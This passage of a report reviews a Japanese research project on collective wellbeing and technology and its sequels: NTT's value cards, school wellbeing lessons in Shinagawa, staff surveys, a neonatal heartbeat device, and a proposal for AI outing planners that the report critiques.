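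Measuring wellbeing could have been consistent with the project's principles. *Information Technology and Wellbeing* (Watanabe, Nanasawa and colleagues) has since discussed ways to measure wellbeing that also make people reflect on it. *Exploring the Effects of a Tool for Awareness and Sharing of Wellbeing* (Yokoyama, Murata and colleagues, 2025) examined whether NTT's later card set helps people understand themselves and others.

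### A discussion of law in place of certification

The members had no guidelines to fit to existing law or to use for certifying products, so they discussed the law more generally. They started from the idea that people's wellbeing may depend less on a law's content than on whether they can see the law as their own.

Their main example was the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which came into effect in 2018. They admired it because it is meant to give people back control over their personal data, and so treats autonomy as part of wellbeing. But they saw that the law relies heavily on consent, and that hardly anyone reads what they agree to. People tire of the constant requests and click to accept, which raises doubts about whether they have made a valid contract.

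The members considered two alternatives. One would let experts use personal data more freely if they had a legal duty to act in the interests of the people concerned. The other, called Authorized Public Purpose Access, would divide data into finer categories so that consent would not have to be all or nothing. The members saw the main disagreement as how far to trust people's free will and how far to protect them from their own choices.

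This discussion is one of the more thoughtful parts of the final report, and it raises a problem for the argument against rules. If most people click "agree" without reading, letting them decide for themselves may in practice mean letting the company decide. A workshop can help only the few dozen people in the room think about what they want, not the millions who will use the product.

### Promises and results

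| What the project promised | What it produced |
|---|---|
| Prototypes, with a public open-source repository | About 50 heartbeat boxes; the final report lists no repository |
| Published guidelines for design and assessment | The workshop manual, with 2,000 printed copies and free downloads in Japanese and English |
| One to two years of trials against written criteria | Five sessions at Shiba no Ie and six in the company series, without such criteria |
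| A path to a technical standard and a certifying body | Discussion of law at a symposium and in a book |
| Workshops, symposia, books and papers | The workshops above, ten symposia, a book and ten papers, none of them peer-reviewed |

The printed manuals went to companies and other organisations interested in wellbeing, and Ando reported a big response, including requests for workshops. The licence lets anyone reuse the text. The book came out in March 2020, the project's last month, according to the National Diet Library's catalogue. The lack of peer-reviewed papers matters less than it would for a purely academic project, since RISTEX also wanted practical results, but it means no journal's referees had checked the claims about the survey, the heartbeat boxes or the manual.

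In the final report, Ando considered the manual and the book together to have met the goal of documenting the concept and the criteria for assessing technology. The official reviewers wrote in July 2020 that the project had abandoned the guidelines partway through. The reviewers' description is more accurate, because a developer with a finished app can use the manual to discuss the app well, but not to find out whether it meets any standard.

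### The reviewers' verdict

The reviewers agreed with the change of plan. They thought guidelines had been the wrong goal for this subject, and that the team was right to value the process of thinking about wellbeing. They praised the team for working out the manual carefully and for turning Heartbeat Picnic into a method others could follow. They also credited the team with helping to popularise the word "wellbeing", which had been much less common in Japan when the project started.

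Apart from the thin account of what was Japanese, the reviewers' main criticism was that as the project turned towards holding workshops, it gave too little thought to how the results should feed back into the design of services. They therefore considered the "information technology" part of the project's title only partly fulfilled, and judged the project's results real but limited. They also found some of the project's use of time hard to justify.

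The criticism is fair even if one accepts the whole argument against rules. Each-individual-centred design still has to produce a design, and the manual gives little help with turning a group's comic strip into the settings, defaults and screens of a product. The team had started on this with Panasonic, the electronics company, by supervising prototypes based on Japanese-style wellbeing. When Ando wrote the final report, the team was still considering whether to test some of the prototypes in Oyamadai, a Tokyo shopping district where Sakakura's students worked with residents.

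## The books, cards and lessons that followed

HITE's funding for the project ended in March 2020, but Watanabe, Chen and Sakakura kept working on wellbeing. Of the later products, only a book published that month came directly from the project. A set of cards started from the project's student survey, but NTT reworked the cards over several years. NTT and its partners then produced a model for schools, an employee survey and a device for hospitals. Watanabe was involved in these as an NTT researcher after the project ended.

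### "Our" wellbeing

The later work centres on "our" wellbeing (*watashitachi*, "we") rather than "my" wellbeing. Watanabe was already using the phrase in a January 2020 interview. He told Kubota in 2026 that to act together, people need a plan that gives each of them something that matters to them, but they don't have to share one another's values or even sympathise with them.

His example is an exercise in which four pupils plan a school trip:

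1. Before anyone suggests a destination, each pupil picks a card that names what they want from the trip. One may choose "close relationships" and another "challenge".
2. They lay the four cards on the table.
3. They look for a trip that fits all four.
4. They check the plan against each card, and change it if it neglects one.

Climbing a hill together, for instance, could suit the first two pupils for different reasons. Neither has to understand the other's reason as long as both are happy to climb. Watanabe thinks the visible cards make it harder to ignore anyone's wishes without discussion, or to just go along with the loudest pupil.

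This is a better idea than the theory of collectivism the project began with, because it doesn't assume that Japanese people base their wellbeing on the group. A student who named sleep, music and exercise in the survey could take part as easily as one who named family and friends. The way people plan makes the wellbeing "ours", and their reasons can stay entirely private.

It is also harder to see what is Japanese about it. Watanabe told Kubota that raising the wellbeing of "us" as a whole is a value rooted in Japan and the rest of East Asia. But two Americans, Roger Fisher and William Ury, gave much the same advice in their 1981 negotiation book, *Getting to Yes*. They recommended finding the interests behind people's demands, then looking for an option that serves all of those interests.

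The method works best when people's wishes are compatible. If one pupil wants to rest and another wants to climb, and there is time for only one outing, pupils can use the cards to see who is about to lose out, but not to decide who should.

### Three books

Watanabe and Chen edited the 2020 collection, whose title means roughly "To create our wellbeing together" and whose subtitle names thought, practice and technology. It combines theory, essays by researchers and practitioners, and a workshop method. The contributors include Mizuno, Kamii and Yasuda from the project. The title uses "our" instead of the "Japanese-style" in the project's name, which is sensible because the project had established little about Japan.

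Watanabe and Chen's 2023 book, *How to Make Wellbeing* in English, is a design guide for connecting "I" and "we". It is for people who make products and services, the intended readers of the abandoned guidelines. Individual wellbeing remained a topic in a 2024 book on IT services that support it, which Watanabe supervised and three others wrote.

The third book, *Well-being Competency*, came out in September 2025 as a practical guide for teachers. Watanabe wrote it with Mayuko Taira, a former junior high school teacher now at Kanazawa Institute of Technology, and Miki Yokoyama. In NTT's *Well-being Competency in Learning, Work, and Research Settings* (2026), Watanabe said he wrote it partly because the Japanese cabinet had approved an education plan in June 2023 that called for "improving well-being rooted in Japanese society", and he expected teachers to worry about how to teach it.

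Over the same years Watanabe moved away from treating wellbeing as a state to reach. He told Kubota that wellbeing becomes suffocating if people imagine an ideal state outside themselves and feel they must always be in it. He prefers to treat the word as an adverb, so that one can live, work, sleep or go to the toilet "wellbeing-ly". In this sense, the Japanese toilet seat with a built-in washer is a wellbeing technology.

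The joke is relevant to designers because every product is used for some activity, and they can ask how to make that activity better. But the adverb doesn't cover everything, since a person may eat, work and sleep in pleasant ways and still be lonely.

### The Cards for Collective Wellbeing

Watanabe told Kubota that people, and children especially, can rarely answer when someone asks them out of the blue what matters to them. The cards give them something to choose from. Each names one possible source of wellbeing, such as absorption, love, consideration for others or peace. NTT left out money and health because they matter to everyone. The cards fall into four colour-coded categories:

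- **I** (pink): one's own feelings and actions.
- **WE** (orange): ties with people close to one.
- **SOCIETY** (blue): ties with society.
- **UNIVERSE** (green): ties with nature, the world and other things larger than oneself.

These are the workshop manual's three categories, with "we/society" split in two. The developers revised the survey-based draft in workshops at schools, companies and welfare organisations. Junior high school pupils kept asking why there was no card for *oshi*, a favourite performer or character whom a fan supports, so the developers added one. The card "Prayer for all things" came from conversations with religious people and from *itadakimasu*, the words of thanks Japanese people say before eating. NTT fixed the list when it published the cards in 2024. There are now 32 cards for adults, 26 for junior high schools and 18 for primary schools.

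RISTEX's reviewers had wanted this kind of revision for the three elements. The developers were still choosing words that people found useful in conversation, so the list is not a finding about what wellbeing consists of.

For workplaces, NTT's *Team Building in the Workplace Using Cards for Collective Well-being* (2023) recommends a slightly different procedure from the one for the school trip. Each member first picks three cards for their own wellbeing and explains the choice to a small group. Each then picks three for the workplace, and the team agrees on three for everyone. Finally, members write down ideas for improving the workplace, comment on one another's ideas with sticky notes and choose three to carry out.

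The second stage does not fit well with the idea of "our" wellbeing. On the school trip, all four cards stay on the table until the plan fits them, but in the workplace a team of eight reduces up to 24 choices to three, so a value that matters to only one person can easily drop out. Employees may also be reluctant to tell a manager what they care about. Both problems are easy to fix by keeping everyone's cards in view when the team judges the ideas and by letting people pass.

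### What the 2025 experiment tested

Yokoyama and colleagues compared the cards with free recall, in which people think of answers without a list. In both conditions, participants identified their values in a workshop and shared them with others. The researchers examined the effects on participants' understanding of themselves and one another. This was the right comparison because talking about one's values may help with or without cards.

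In his January 2026 talk, Watanabe said the result showed that the cards prompt people to recall what matters to them from a wider perspective. This is believable but not very surprising, since someone who has just read "peace" is more likely to mention peace. The card may have reminded them of a value they already held, or it may have suggested a respectable answer. The researchers had also developed the cards themselves, so a test by an outside team would be useful. The workshop experiment was about understanding, so it can't show whether people who use the cards get on better months later, or feel better.

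The experiment helps explain the project's survey results. The students had answered without a list, and they might have named more relational and social sources if they had used cards. If so, the cards would be good for starting a conversation but poor for measuring how collectivist people are.

### Ten competencies

The model in the 2025 book shifts attention from what people value to what they are able to do. NTT and Kanazawa Institute of Technology use "competency" for a practical ability that includes attitudes and judgement as well as knowledge. They crossed three of the card categories with thinking, feeling and acting, and added a single competency for UNIVERSE:

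| | Thinking | Feeling | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | Explore and understand oneself | Accept and respect oneself | Regulate oneself |
| **WE** | Understand the other person | Accept and respect the other person | Adjust the relationship |
| **SOCIETY** | Understand social groups | Accept and respect social groups | Adjust relations within groups |
| **UNIVERSE** | Take a global view and act for a sustainable future | | |

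Watanabe expects the I competencies to help people open up to others, the WE competencies to help them work together, and the SOCIETY competencies to help them take part in public life. Pupils can acquire them in any order.

The grid is useful for planning because a teacher can see, for example, that a term's lessons have covered self-understanding five times and social groups not at all. But it may not describe ten separate abilities. A child who understands a friend well may also tend to accept the friend and repair the friendship after a quarrel, in which case several boxes measure much the same thing.

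The book describes two ways of teaching the competencies. A "targeted" lesson has a competency as its main aim, while an "arranged" lesson adds one to an ordinary subject. In a Japanese class, for instance, the teacher may ask students what kind of wellbeing the main character valued, instead of the usual request to imagine themselves in the character's place. Watanabe favours arranged lessons partly because teachers are busy and the national curriculum fixes the hours for each subject.

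### Shinagawa's schools

The largest school programme is in Shinagawa, one of Tokyo's 23 wards. In *しながわウェルビーイング教育のあゆみ*, Shinagawa's Board of Education (2026) reports that 16 schools took part in the fiscal year from April 2025. The board plans to add about 16 more in each of the next two years and to have all 46 of its municipal schools teaching wellbeing in fiscal 2028. Watanabe and Taira advise the whole programme, and Sakakura is responsible for its work with communities.

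At Fujimidai Junior High School, the lead school, the pupil on duty announces each morning which kind of wellbeing to value that day, and a pupils' committee collects the choices in a calendar. First-year pupils also played "Super Happy Birthday", a card game that Kishikawa, Sakakura and colleagues designed to strengthen the competencies and describe in *Development and Validation of Learning Program in Junior High Schools*. At Shinagawa Gakuen, which covers all nine years of compulsory schooling, parents at a class meeting guessed which card their child would choose.

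Ito Elementary School built its programme on writing lessons. Second-year pupils watched a video letter from a teacher of first-years who wanted to know how to enjoy a rainy break, and wrote instructions for making simple toys. The lesson sounds good, but it is hard to tell what the competency codes in its plan added. The school hypothesised that good teaching in any subject naturally builds the competencies. If that is right, the codes are mostly a new name for what teachers already do well. The school does report that teachers changed how they ran lessons and spoke to children.

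Teachers at Shinagawa Gakuen also saw pupils' vocabulary grow and found some situations easier to handle, and Watanabe told Kubota that teachers elsewhere were surprised how readily children spoke up. These are impressions from people who were running the programme. The board plans to evaluate it with questions from the national survey of pupils and some of its own. Its action plan of November 2025 lists examples, including whether children like going to school, where they would place their life on a scale from 0 to 10, and whether they know the word "wellbeing". The last question will show that the lessons took place, but not whether they helped.

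Because the expansion is gradual, the board has until 2028 to compare schools that have started with schools that haven't, using the same questions before and after. The comparison would be imperfect if keener schools joined first, but much better than asking only the schools that took part. The board's superintendent wrote that wellbeing will not become a new item for grading, which should reduce the risk of a shy child getting a low mark for "adjusting relationships".

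### NTT's own employees

NTT has surveyed about 110,000 employees across its group on what they value at work. It added these questions to its annual staff survey in fiscal 2023. According to NTT, trusting and being trusted, giving and receiving gratitude, and contributing to society ranked highly. Younger employees tended to choose I values, while those in their fifties and people in senior positions gave more weight to WE and SOCIETY values.

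This partly supports one defence of the project's theory, that the student survey looked individualist because the respondents were young. But the two surveys differ in almost every other way. The students answered an open question about their lives, while the employees answered their employer's questions about work. "Contributing to society" is a natural answer to give an employer that runs a national telephone network. The pattern also does not prove that people change with age, because the older employees may have held these values at 25, or the company may promote people who hold them.

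Watanabe concluded that younger staff need security and new challenges, and that older staff need measures that emphasise personal ties and contributions to society. NTT still has to test whether acting on these conclusions improves engagement. They may also be a bad guide to individuals, because wellbeing differs from person to person. A manager might assume that a 55-year-old wants to mentor others when she wants a hard technical problem.

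Some of NTT's other workplace research is based instead on "Self-as-We", a concept from the philosopher Yasuo Deguchi. In *共同行為の場を評価する Self-as-We尺度の開発*, 戸田, 横山 and colleagues explain that Deguchi starts from the claim that nobody can perform any bodily action alone, because many other agents must also play a part. He concludes that the self who acts is really a "we". The school-trip exercise does not require pupils to share this or any other view of the self.

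### Services and standards

NTT has also returned to the question of how to turn talk about wellbeing into a service, which the workshop manual neglected. Its *Well-being Design Framework* has four steps: gather people, learn what each of them values, develop ideas together and evaluate those ideas. The designers go through the steps by themselves, then again with the people who will use the service. This improves on company workshops attended only by employees, although users join after the designers have set the direction.

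Watanabe's example of an "arranged" product is a running shoe. The maker could link it to an app that records distance, to give runners a sense of accomplishment, or let friends who train together choose matching designs. Runners might enjoy either, but both are also ordinary ways to sell shoes. A company would have to check whether runners benefited before claiming that the product improved their wellbeing.

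In November 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 25554, a guideline for promoting wellbeing in communities. Hiroshi Sato of a Japanese national research institute chaired the work. In 2025 Watanabe, Sato and two others proposed a way for organisations to check their own processes against the guideline. The HITE project had wanted a standard for technology, but ISO 25554 covers how an organisation promotes wellbeing, so a company could follow it carefully and still release a harmful app.

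### A heartbeat from intensive care

The hospital device comes from Heartbeat Picnic. NTT and Iwate Medical University are developing it for the families of newborns in intensive care, many of them premature. A webcam sends pictures of the baby to a screen, and the family holds a device that vibrates in time with the baby's heart. These parents have few chances to touch their child, which can make bonding difficult and raises the risk of postnatal depression.

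This is perhaps the most convincing use of the technology, because the parents already care about the baby but lack a way to be close. A trial could compare families who get pictures and vibration with families who get only pictures, and measure bonding and depression in both. Some parents might find the heartbeat frightening, especially if its rhythm changed and no nurse was there to explain. Watanabe described the device to Kubota as joint research. He acknowledged that services like this often have small markets and that NTT has yet to work out how to sustain them.

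### What Watanabe proposes for AI

On 28 January 2026, Watanabe gave a talk in Tokyo's wellbeing-technology series that set out three jobs for AI. His example was an assistant for a family outing by car:

1. **Making wishes visible.** The AI talks with the family and helps them put vague wishes into words. They might want to see animals they never normally meet, enjoy time with their child and try unusual local food.
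2. **Composing a plan.** A second AI combines these wishes with data about the area and suggests a route: a safari park, a quiet stop at a café in the woods and a special dinner. It can change the route along the way.
3. **Reviewing and updating.** A third AI looks back on the day with the family and compares what they hoped for with what the service measured.

This is the school-trip exercise with software in place of the cards and group discussion. In the slides, Watanabe limits AI's role to helping users provide for their own wellbeing together, and says it should not make decisions for people or give them wellbeing.

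That limit is harder to keep than it sounds. The first job includes helping people form their wishes as well as express them, and a family can't easily tell which wishes came from the conversation. The second AI leaves the final choice to the family but decides which places they hear about. If a café can pay to appear on the route, the family should know.

The third job could also turn the software into the kind of technology that Watanabe and colleagues criticised in 2022. They objected to technology that tries to maximise people's satisfaction scores, because it treats people as objects to control. If the software simply uses the gap between the hopes and the measurements to choose the next route, it is maximising a score. The people in the car could instead have a useful conversation about the gap on the way home.

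In the talk, Watanabe sketched a service and marked several parts of it as problems for the future. AI would have to recognise wishes that people can't put into words, and help people with conflicting interests reach agreement. He also hoped it could motivate people to do things that are important but unappealing. Someone has to decide what is important, and an assistant that keeps to his limit would have to leave that decision to the user.
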